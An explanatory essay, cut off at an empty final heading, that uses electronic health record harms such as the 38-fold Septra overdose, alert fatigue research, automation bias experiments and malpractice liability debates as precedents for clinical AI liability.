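# Electronic health record harm and alert fatigue as precedents for clinical AI liability

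## How electronic health records have harmed patients

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital or medical practice uses to keep patient records, place orders and show results. It replaced the paper chart and, with computerized order entry, the prescription pad. A doctor chooses a drug, dose and schedule on a screen, and the order goes straight to the pharmacy. Most such systems include clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or warnings, such as an alert that a new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. Clinicians can usually override an alert they disagree with, meaning they dismiss it and proceed as planned.

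Hospitals are now adding clinical AI, meaning machine-learning tools, including language models, that predict, diagnose or recommend in patient care. The electronic health record (EHR) is a close precedent. In both cases, a computer shows its output to a clinician who stays formally in charge, and somebody has to decide who pays when a patient is hurt.

The early case for electronic health records was largely about safety. In *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, Salber (2015) recalls a health policy conference where the politician Newt Gingrich declared that "paper kills". Digital systems delivered some of the promised safety gains. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that order entry systems have markedly reduced prescribing errors, largely by standardizing doses, providing decision support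 and eliminating handwriting and transcription mistakes.

Adoption then came fast because the federal government paid for it. Under the 2009 HITECH Act (Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health), Medicare and Medicaid rewarded "meaningful use" of certified systems. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) puts the federal money at $30 billion. It also reports the view of Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), that the speed itself did damage. Most fields go digital over ten or twenty years, Wachter argues, and early adopters find the problems while everyone else is still on paper, but American medicine skipped much of that stage.

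When a patient is hurt, the ordinary rules of malpractice apply. The patient must prove four elements, which Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, list as duty, breach, causation and damages. The clinician must have owed the patient care, fallen short of the standard of care (what a reasonably prudent clinician would have done), and thereby caused an injury that a court can compensate with money. A hospital is also liable for the negligence of its employees. Software mostly complicates breach and causation, because it can be hard to establish whether a prudent clinician would have caught a mistake that a screen made more likely, or whose lapse caused the harm when several people and machines handled the same order.

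### A 38-fold overdose

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came to UCSF's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He regularly took Septra, a common antibiotic, and his correct dose was one 160 mg pill, but he swallowed 38½ pills. *The Digital Doctor*, Wachter's 2015 book on the computerization of medicine, centers on how this error happened.

In Salber's retelling, the error began when a pharmacist asked the resident (a doctor in training) who had ordered the drug to change her entry so that the dose would come to 160 mg. She typed 160, meaning the total dose. But the ordering screen, part of an EHR made by Epic, defaulted to the unit of the previous entry, which was milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Each pill holds 160 mg, so an order for 160 mg/kg comes to one pill per kilogram, which implies about 38½ pills for this boy.

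The system produced warnings, but the resident dismissed hers, in large part because colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts," according to AHRQ's primer. The pharmacist who processed the order also overrode the warnings. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports Wachter's explanation that alerts came constantly, often over trivial matters, and the software did not distinguish grave errors from slight inaccuracies. Clinicians override most drug alerts, so neither the resident nor the pharmacist was acting unusually for the profession.

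After the pharmacy, no person counted the pills. A robot picked them and sealed them in bar-coded packets. The surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2015) argues in *The downsides of automating health care* that twenty years earlier, a pharmacist counting out 38½ tablets would probably have stopped. Nobody can test that guess, but it is plausible.

The nurse was the last safeguard, and she had doubts. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she thought of asking the head nurse, saw that the head nurse was busy, and scanned the barcode on the first pill instead. The scanner confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was part of a research program. She was a "float" nurse on a ward she did not know, and the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. He took them all. Later he complained of tingling and numbness, then had a grand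 mal seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

In Seegert's account, the nurse ignored alerts, as the others did, while GBH mentions only a confirmation at her step, not a warning. The difference matters because a barcode check only compares the pill in hand with the order on file. If the order is wrong, the check still passes, and that confirmation carried more authority than the nurse's own unease. The robot had the same weakness. The only real check was at ordering, and the several devices that followed, though they looked like separate safeguards, treated the order as correct.

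UCSF's root cause analysis identified several causes, according to Skeptical Scalpel: an overly complex ordering program, a nurse on an unfamiliar floor, a satellite pharmacy that was too busy and too open to distraction, alert fatigue, and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. Alert fatigue is declining attention to on-screen warnings because most of them are unhelpful. Wachter still favored computers over paper, under which an order could pass through as many as 50 steps. "Today we are far safer with computers than without them," he said in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015).

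### Counting the harm in malpractice claims

One case, however well documented, cannot show how often such harm occurs, so the usual next step is to look at malpractice insurers' files. These insurers employ coders who read each claim and tag the factors that contributed to the injury. Some tags concern the EHR.

The best-known count is by Graber, Siegal and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic health record-related events in medical malpractice claims*, which first appeared online in 2015. They searched a national database run by CRICO, the insurance group of the Harvard medical institutions, covering two years of cases. They found 248 with an EHR-related factor. That was under 1% of all cases in the database, as Health Data Management's *Health IT mistakes can hurt patient safety* reports, and about 80% of the 248 involved moderate or severe harm. Tewfik and colleagues give the split by setting: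 59% arose in ambulatory care (doctors' offices and clinics), 31% among hospital inpatients and 10% in emergency departments. Deaths were likelier among the inpatients. A later CRICO's *Malpractice Risks Associated with Electronic Health Records*-style breakdown would be welcome for every insurer

In claims from 2011 through 2015, 57% of emergency cases ended in serious harm, compared with 45% of inpatient cases and 39% of ambulatory cases.

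Graber and colleagues also classified the cases by cause. Coders found a system cause (design, a malfunction, misrouted data) in 58% of cases and a user cause (a wrong entry, a careless copy and paste) in 63%. These add up to 121%, so at least 21% of cases had both. Dana Siegal, one of the study's main contributors, doubted that the line between the two is firm. She asked whether a clinician who enters wrong data because a drop-down field is hard to use has made a user error or run into a system fault. The Septra order could be classified as either.

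The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, found similar proportions. In *EHRs Continue to Lead to Medical Malpractice Suits*, Ranum counts 216 claims closed from 2010 to 2018 in which an EHR contributed to injury, or 1.1% of all claims closed. System issues were present in 48% of the 216 claims and user issues in 60%. In one case, a doctor typed "FLO" to order Flonase, a nasal spray, and the software selected Flomax, a prostate drug that can lower blood pressure. No alert fired, although the patient was a woman, and she went to the emergency department with dizziness. In another, a doctor clicked the wrong dose of morphine on a menu that offered 15 mg and 200 mg.

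Ranum describes these claims as rising, from seven in 2010 to an average of 22.5 a year in 2017 and 2018, but the totals suggest a less steady trend. The other 164 claims date from 2011 to 2016, an average of about 27 a year, which is higher than the average for 2017 and 2018. Alert fatigue hardly appears in the claims. Coders tagged user-related alert problems in five of the 216, and a missing or failed alert in 15. Either dismissed warnings seldom lead to lawsuits, or claim files seldom record them. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since a file is more likely to record the wrong dose than the many pointless alerts that came before it.

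*Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings* (Krevat, Samuel and colleagues, 2023) provides a partial check on the reliability of CRICO's coders. The study covered 238 outpatient claims, closed between January 2015 and September 2021, that the coders had tagged as both diagnosis-related and EHR-related. Two physicians read each claim summary, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. They confirmed a diagnostic problem in 199 claims. Of those, they judged the EHR a potential contributor in 122, thought it had played no part in 44, and could not tell in 33. The physicians therefore upheld both tags in only about half of the original 238 claims. They did not review claims without both tags, which would include any the coders had missed.

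Of the 122 cases, 112 involved the testing stage, in which a clinician orders a test, someone carries it out and the result has to reach a person who will act on it. The outcome was a missed or delayed diagnosis in 87 cases and a wrong diagnosis in 33. Insurers' files recorded a judgment or settlement in 91. In these cases a result went astray or a clinician misread it, and the disease had more time to progress, whereas the patient in the Septra case swallowed an overdose.

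CRICO's 2025 teaching case, *EHR Issue or Unmet Standard of Care*, describes a nurse practitioner who typed a patient's antibiotic allergy into a pre-operative note but not into the designated allergy section. A resident then ordered that antibiotic. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a national survey of Swiss physicians from January 2026, draws on what doctors have seen rather than on court cases. Its category for ordering, decision support and alerts has 97 entries. One respondent described a system that accepts dangerously high doses for newborns, and another attributed two lumbar punctures performed despite blood thinners to an alert that never appeared.

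The claims studies cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm. The "under 1%" figure is a share of lawsuits and claims, so it does not show how many patients EHRs affected or injured. Few injured patients sue, and many never learn that software played a part. When patients do sue, the software's role is counted only if a coder notices it. The count could therefore be far too low, though Krevat's result suggests that it also includes some cases it should not. Patients who sue also tend to have serious injuries, because a small injury rarely repays the cost of a case, so the 80% figure partly reflects which patients sue.

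### The Massachusetts survey

One study seems to conflict with the evidence of harm. *The relationship between electronic health records and malpractice claims* (Quinn, Kats and colleagues, 2012) linked surveys of Massachusetts physicians from 2005 and 2007 to a large insurer's closed claims to examine whether doctors face fewer claims once they have an EHR. *EHRs associated with fewer malpractice claims, study indicates* (I.M. Matters, 2012) reports that 275 physicians had 51 claims, 49 from before they adopted an EHR and two from after.

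The physicians had 49 claims before adopting an EHR and two after, but most of them had practiced far longer without an EHR than with one. Quinn and colleagues allowed for this by counting insured years before and after adoption. They estimated a relative risk of 0.16, a sixfold reduction, whereas the raw counts suggest nearly twenty-fivefold. If 0.16 is close to a simple ratio of the two rates, the physicians had roughly four insured years before adoption for every year after (0.16 × 49 ÷ 2 ≈ 3.9). At the earlier rate, the years after adoption would have produced twelve or thirteen claims instead of two.

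That is still a large gap, but it rests on very few events. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.71, and two more claims after adoption would have doubled the estimate. Early adopters also supplied a disproportionate share of the time with an EHR. WBUR's *Mass. Study* (2012) quotes the paper's own acknowledgment that these doctors may have been less likely to attract claims anyway. Steven Simon, a co-author, told American Medical News (2012) that several years can pass between an injury and a claim. Years with an EHR fell late in the study period, so some injuries from those years may not yet have led to closed claims.

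An earlier Massachusetts survey shows how much a comparison can depend on which doctors are in each group. HealthDay's *Electronic Health Records May Reduce Malpractice Claims* reports that 6.1% of physicians with EHRs had a paid malpractice claim, compared with 10.8% of those without, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for specialty, practice size and a few other traits.

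The Massachusetts results do not contradict Graber's. An EHR can prevent more errors than it causes and still cause some, so total claims could fall while including a new kind that paper records never produced. The survey is decent evidence that EHRs did not set off a wave of litigation among early adopters. It provides little evidence about the hospitals that bought systems in a hurry after 2009, because its data stop in 2007.

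### From health records to chatbots on ECRI's lists

ECRI, a nonprofit that tests medical devices and collects reports of safety incidents, publishes two annual top-ten lists that people often confuse. One covers patient safety concerns of every kind, and the other covers hazards from health technology. *ECRI Institute releases top 10 patient safety concerns* (Mathias, 2017) reports that information management in EHRs ranked first on the 2017 concerns list, and the implementation and use of clinical decision support ranked third. Infusion errors topped that year's hazards list, according to 24x7's *Dangerous infusion errors top health technology hazards report*.

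AI tops both of ECRI's lists for 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* puts chatbot misuse first on the hazards list, and its *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* puts "Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma" first on the concerns list. The top hazard had earlier been infusion pumps, and the top concern health records.

ECRI's rankings rely partly on expert judgment, so they don't show that AI now injures more patients than EHRs do. I Advance Senior Care's *Top 10 patient safety concerns for 2017* explains that ECRI based that year's concerns list on incident reports, health care providers' worries and its experts' judgment. The 2026 process was similar. According to Advisory Board's *ECRI names the top 10 patient safety concerns* (2026), ECRI and its affiliate, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, proposed topics with supporting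 evidence, members and the public nominated others, and a panel of experts evaluated them. For the hazards list, ECRI's staff weigh severity, frequency, breadth, insidiousness and profile, according to 24x7, and a hazard must also be at least partly preventable. Frequency is only one of these factors, so a problem can rise on the list because it is new, hard to spot or much discussed.

A hazard's rank is therefore a judgment about what hospitals should attend to next. ECRI's main example of chatbot danger is consistent with this, since it comes from a test. ECRI asked a chatbot whether an electrosurgical return electrode could go over a patient's shoulder blade, and the chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which risks burns. Older problems have stayed on the list under other names. The ninth hazard for 2026 is technology designs that prompt unsafe clinical workflows. ECRI's *Examining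 the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* gives "improper default settings" as an example, the same fault that turned an order for one Septra pill into an order for 38½.

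## Why clinicians ignore alerts and may trust AI too much

Clinicians dismiss most alerts because most are unhelpful, more than out of carelessness. Dangerous orders are rare, so even a warning system that distinguishes them from safe orders fairly well will fire mostly on safe ones.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 of every 1,000 drug orders are dangerous, and an alert has 90% sensitivity (it fires on 90% of dangerous orders) and 90% specificity (it does not fire on 90% of safe ones). It fires on 9 of the 10 dangerous orders and 99 of the 990 safe ones, so only 9 of the 108 alerts, or about 8%, are correct. A doctor who dismissed all 108 unread would be right 99 times but would let 9 dangerous orders through.

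Raising the sensitivity to 100% barely changes this, since 10 of 109 alerts would then be right. Raising the specificity to 99% helps far more, because it cuts the false alarms to about 10, and nearly half of the alerts are then right.

The invented numbers are fairly close to some real ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders (10.5%). Reviewers read the medical records behind 382 of the alerts and judged 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The match is partly luck, because the researchers sampled 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant. The clinically relevant share of all alerts was probably higher.

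Some alerts are also badly built. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that tells physicians to verify a patient's home medications, but fires when physicians open the task before the pharmacist has finished. Another, about suicidal patients, relies on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list, regardless of why the patient was admitted.

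### What an override rate measures

Clinicians override a large share of alerts in almost every setting studied. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, reports override rates of 46% to 96%. The pooled rate for drug-interaction alerts alone is about 80%.

Someone has to review each override to judge whether patients were worse off, because the override rate alone doesn't show this. Over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73% of medication alerts, and about 40% of those overrides were inappropriate, so clinicians dismissed good advice in roughly 29 of every 100 alerts. The share of appropriate overrides varied widely by alert type. It was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts, but only 2% for alerts suggesting a different drug because of poor kidney function. A hospital could switch off most of the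 duplicate-drug alerts at little risk, but switching off most of the kidney alerts would be dangerous.

Clinicians in intensive care units at a Boston hospital overrode a higher share of alerts, 88.5%, but reviewers judged 82% of the overrides they examined appropriate. Inappropriate overrides were followed by 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100, compared with 2.7 per 100 for appropriate overrides. Only four of the 56 injuries were definite. The clinicians were not dismissing every alert, since they overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only 2% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients.

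That kind of sorting fits poorly with the usual explanation, alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) points out that fatigue would be a more convincing cause if clinicians overrode every type of alert at a similar rate. When the rates differ, clinicians may instead be misjudging one type of alert, or that type may be poorly designed, and cutting the number of alerts might not help.

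Ray and colleagues also found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning a criterion for deciding whether it is present, and that one used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. By that standard, a doctor who dismisses 90% of alerts from the first day, correctly judging that 90% are useless, does not have alert fatigue.

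The AHRQ primer draws firmer conclusions from the research: alerts are modestly effective at best, clinicians override the vast majority of them, including "critical" ones, and fatigue grows as clinicians are exposed to more alerts. The last finding is the most worrying because it implies that the problem will get worse unless somebody redesigns the system.

### Overload or desensitization

Exposure to alerts could reduce attention in at least two ways. Clinicians may be overloaded with more information than they can sort, so they stop looking for the useful part. They may also become desensitized to a particular alert and respond to it less as the months pass. Overload calls for fewer useless alerts, while desensitization calls for alerts that clinicians are not yet used to.

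*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records covered three and a half years and included about 1.3 million reminders (for vaccines, cancer screening and the like) and 326,000 drug alerts.

The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in acceptance, which would take 19% down to about 13%. Acceptance also fell by a relative 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no difference. The typical clinician accepted almost no drug alerts, so any pattern there would have been hard to detect.

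Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who often saw the same alert for the same patient within a year were less likely to accept alerts. They did not find that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a new alert across all their patients. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly launched reminders. That reminder was about flu shots for patients over 65, many of whom had probably had the shot elsewhere by late in the season.

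This favors overload, though not decisively. Six reminders are few, and Ancker and colleagues cite another experiment in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians who receive more reminders may also differ from the others in other ways. And clinicians who received more *drug* alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload explanation. Still, base rates alone can explain the finding on repeats. If a doctor has already considered and rejected a warning about a patient, the same warning next month adds little information. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time.

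The clearest result on raising acceptance that Ancker and colleagues cite comes from a hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Pharmacists' override rate afterward fell from 93% to 86%, so acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. Nurse practitioners in the New York data accepted drug alerts about four times as often as physicians did, though the rates were only 0.9% and 0.2%.

AHRQ recommends removing inconsequential alerts, tailoring the rest to the patient (for example, warning about a drug that can damage the kidneys only when the patient is at high risk), and interrupting clinicians only for severe hazards. Vendors have been slow to remove alerts, partly because they fear lawsuits, but hospitals can make some of these changes themselves. The Children's Hospital Association (2026) describes a hospital that cut its alerts by 52% using a team that met weekly and prioritized comments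 frontline staff had typed into the record system. Many of the alerts had come from EHR teams who were not clinicians. However, reducing the number of alerts does not by itself make patients safer, and removing the wrong ones could cause harm.

### Bedside alarms and a sepsis model

Alarm fatigue is the same decline in response to the sounds of bedside monitors and devices. AHRQ cites a count of more than 2 million alerts in one month from the monitors of 66 intensive care beds, or about 1,000 per bed per day. AHRQ gives the rate as 187 per patient per day, but that figure covers only audible alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, reports that the effects of alerting were mainly negative in 30 of 48 studies and that staff sometimes disabled alarms.

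Alarm-related deaths are better documented than deaths related to on-screen alerts, though still poorly. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so these counts are minimums. A 2011 Boston Globe investigation, cited by AHRQ, identified more than 200 deaths over five years.

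Machine learning does not remove the problem if it just produces more alerts. Epic, the EHR vendor, sold hospitals a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. At the threshold tested, it flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of its flags were correct, not much better than the invented drug alert above, although sepsis was much more common (7% of hospitalizations) than the dangerous orders in that example. These figures describe an earlier version of the model. Epic overhauled it in 2022 and, as STAT reported that year, began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients'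 data before use.

### When the AI is wrong

Clinicians can also make the opposite error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. For example, the nurse who scanned the first of 38½ antibiotic pills took the scanner's confirmation to mean that the dose was correct.

How much harm this does depends on the share of cases the AI gets wrong, e, and the share of those errors the clinician catches, c. An AI error reaches the patient in e(1 − c) of all cases. If the AI is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases and clinicians catch 70% of its errors, 30 of the 100 errors reach patients. If a new version halves the error rate to 5% and clinicians still catch 70%, only 15 errors get through. But if clinicians check less carefully and catch only 30%, 35 get through, more than before the upgrade.

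There are good reasons to expect clinicians to catch a smaller share of an AI model's errors as the model improves. If its error rate falls from one case in ten to one in twenty, each check is half as likely to find an error, so clinicians have less reason to check. The remaining errors are also probably harder to spot, because a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes. This is the reverse of the base-rate problem with alerts. With both, clinicians learn how reliable a machine usually is and respond to that, which works well in ordinary cases but badly in exceptions, such as a valid alert or an AI error.

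In *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) doubt that hospitals can rely on clinicians to catch AI's mistakes, because people are poor at watching for rare failures in a system that usually works. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Automation complacency* that checking AI output can become "rubber stamping", and that developers who worry mainly about liability will add to both alert fatigue and complacency.

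The formula partly supports the argument that better AI changes the problem. If the AI in the example errs in only 2% of cases, at most 20 errors per 1,000 cases reach patients even when nobody checks its output, compared with 30 under the old model and its more watchful clinicians. Fewer errors reach patients once the AI's error rate falls below the share of cases in which an error used to reach them. The danger comes before that point, when the AI is accurate enough that clinicians relax but still makes too many errors to go unchecked.

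Experiments show that c can be low. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic scores averaged 73% across all six cases, compared with 85% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If performance did not change on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

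Some physicians who agree with a wrong AI would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounts for this by running the AI in every consultation but showing physicians its suggestions in only some, chosen at random. Thirteen Spanish physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56% of cases if they could see its suggestions and in 39% if they could not. The 17-point gap is a better estimate of over-reliance than the 56% figure, but it was not statistically significant. Overall, the tool raised the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three from 62% to 75%. At least one author is affiliated with the tool's manufacturer.

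How the advice is presented also matters. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI's answer with its citations, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, though there was no randomized control group. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, but the gap is very large. Citations are supposed to help readers catch errors, but here they seem to have made some errors more persuasive.

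A good track record may also lead clinicians to trust AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Feedback does not reliably correct misplaced trust either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that physicians struggled to learn from treatment results that contradicted an AI's classification of fictitious patients.

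Clinicians vary in how much they rely on AI. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a sample made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI of any quality.

All of these experiments used simulated work, and several planted errors far more often than a usable product would make them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial with a lower error rate. Pathologists made 5,264 readings with the AI's prediction on display, and the prediction was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. The researchers counted 12 readings, 0.2% of the total, as harm from adopting the AI's error. The pathologists did not necessarily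 catch the other 108, since they may have misread some of those whether or not they had the AI's help. But the harm was small, which is consistent with the formula when e is small.

### When the override is the mistake

The formula also omits correct AI advice that clinicians reject. It counts the AI errors they fail to catch, but as the AI improves, rejected correct advice becomes the larger worry.

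*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening. Thirteen clinicians diagnosed 100 ear images alone and, three months later, diagnosed them again with an AI that was 95% accurate. When their first diagnosis had differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 79% of the time. When they still disagreed with it, they were right in only 32% of cases. The professors rejected the AI's answer more often than the senior residents did (34% against 16%) and ended up less accurate (90% against 94%). The study had only three professors and used only images on which two experts had agreed, so it doesn't establish that senior residents are better than professors at working with AI, but it does show that experts can be too confident in their own judgment.

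A Microsoft study, published in *Science* in October 2026 and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, found a wider gap. Microsoft's AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

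Those percentages limit how often a disagreement could favor the physician. In the overlap most favorable to physicians, they would be right in every hard case the AI got wrong. Physicians alone would then be right in 17% of the hard cases, and the AI alone in 64%. So when exactly one of them is right in a hard case, it is the AI at least 79% of the time.

Adding a clinician to a strong AI does not necessarily improve the results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two randomized trials, one on managing patients and a 2026 trial on diagnosis. In both, physicians did better with an AI than with conventional resources, but physicians using AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.

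Simulations don't show that clinicians should always defer to AI, because the physicians in them have no more information than the AI does. A physician at the bedside may know something that nobody has entered in the record. Saadeh and colleagues give the example of a discharge algorithm that clears a patient for physical therapy at home, although the patient cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs.

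## Who was held liable for record errors and ignored alerts

When a clinician overrides an alert, the software usually records it in the audit trail, a log of what appeared on the user's screen and what the user clicked or dismissed. This log can become evidence in court. For the doctor in the invented example who dismissed every alert, it would show nine dangerous orders that went ahead after a warning.

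Ridgely and Greenberg, in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012), argue that fear of lawsuits helped produce the excess of alerts. Vendors' lawyers advised them that leaving out a drug interaction could lead to a claim, so vendors built systems that warn about nearly everything. Vendors also used contracts to stop hospitals from changing the severity levels of the warnings. Clinicians started ignoring warnings. Ridgely and Greenberg call this a "Catch-22" because clinicians cannot pay attention to every warning, but the audit trail records each one they ignore, creating evidence against them.

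This loop can continue even if lawsuits over missing alerts are very rare. An extra alert costs the vendor almost nothing, because clinicians spend the time reading it, while a missing alert might lead to an expensive lawsuit. A vendor that considers only its own costs will therefore include the alert.

Warning about everything may not protect vendors. Ridgely and Greenberg point out that a plaintiff could argue that excessive warnings are a design defect because they make all the warnings useless. They don't know whether vendors face more legal risk from warning too much or too little. The title of a 2011 article they cite, by Kesselheim and colleagues, says these systems could be changed to reduce alert fatigue while keeping the risk of lawsuits low.

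For clinicians, decision support adds legal risk mostly through the evidence it creates. A doctor who misses a drug interaction despite the software would presumably have missed it without the software. Ridgely and Greenberg therefore expect decision support to add liability only if it changes the standard of care or preserves proof of negligence that a plaintiff could not otherwise get. They cite two Louisiana cases in which a physician fell short of the standard of care by not considering warnings in a printed drug reference, and suggest that a warning on the physician's own screen would be more damaging. The software's log can also help the defense, for example by documenting that a doctor followed a guideline.

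### A search for lawsuits

Ridgely and Greenberg checked how often drug interactions led to lawsuits. In one national database of jury verdicts, settlements and arbitrations, a search for drug interactions returned 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against physicians over an interaction. A second database returned four results, none of them relevant. A search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000. They concluded that substantially fewer than one in 100 malpractice cases involved drug interactions.

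A broader search of federal and state verdict databases, with more terms, found no interaction cases. That is odd given the first search's results, and suggests that the counts depend heavily on the query's wording. Two cases were somewhat relevant. In one, a computerized testing system treated a high result as an error and did not report it to the physician, and the patient died. In the other, which concerned an electronic record that could not be amended, the doctor won.

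The risk of being sued over an ignored interaction alert therefore seems to have been far smaller than feared, which fits the small number of alert problems in insurers' claim files. But Ridgely and Greenberg did not know how complete the databases were, and many hospitals had only recently begun to adopt this software. Rare cases can also have large effects. In the 1980s, a young woman named Libby Zion died in a New York hospital after an alleged drug interaction. The trial verdict against her doctors set no legal precedent, but the controversy led to limits on trainee doctors' working hours.

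### A shorter list of alerts

Ridgely and Greenberg's main proposal is a list of clinically significant drug interactions that medical societies would agree on and vendors could use free of charge. If enough clinicians adopted it, the list could become part of the standard of care, and a doctor would have a good answer to a plaintiff who asked why an obscure interaction had not triggered a warning. All order entry systems in the Netherlands already used a national drug interaction database.

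The federal government could endorse the list through the "meaningful use" rules or through its certification of EHR software. It had already passed up one opportunity when commenters on the 2010 rules asked for alerts on only the most critical interactions. The Medicare agency acknowledged alert fatigue but replied that evaluating each alert was beyond the scope of the program. The certification rules did require software to let some users, such as administrators, adjust the alerts.

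Another option was approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a Class III device, the highest-risk category, pre-empts state injury claims against its maker. If the FDA put decision support in that category, vendors would have much less reason to warn about everything. But they would have to go through the approval process, and injured patients would lose most claims against them, leaving clinicians and hospitals as the likely defendants.

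Finally, Congress could create a safe harbor that would prevent plaintiffs from using a clinician's choice of the shorter list as evidence of negligence. The clinician would remain liable for other mistakes. Ridgely and Greenberg doubt their own proposal because they found no compelling evidence that the shorter list would increase anyone's liability, and therefore saw little justification for overriding state law.

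Hoffman and Podgurski (2012), in *Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, object to a list of drug pairs that doctors should never combine. They prefer alerts that explain the risk, the evidence, any mitigating factors and what to do, so that clinicians keep their discretion. This would help a doctor who reads the alert, but better explanations alone do not reduce the number of alerts. Hoffman and Podgurski also propose a process for choosing which interactions should trigger alerts, and suggest using data on alert accuracy as evidence in malpractice cases. Such data could help a doctor show that the kind of alert they dismissed was usually wrong.

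Daniel (2012), a policy director at the federal office that had funded the work, responded in *Addressing Liability and Clinical Decision Support*. She agreed that a consensus list could help but expected it to be expensive and hard to keep current, especially as genetic information complicates drug interactions. She also thought FDA review would not fix problems in how hospitals set up and use the software. Her most important point was that contract terms limiting vendors' liability may relieve them of the need to fix alert fatigue.

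Vendors protected by these contracts still have reason to fear lawsuits, as the loop assumes, because a contract between a vendor and a hospital does not bind the patient, who never signed it. A patient can still sue the vendor over a missing warning, but the hospital, whose staff put up with the useless warnings, may have signed away its right to complain. Vendors would then have more reason to add alerts than to remove them.

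### How vendors limited their liability

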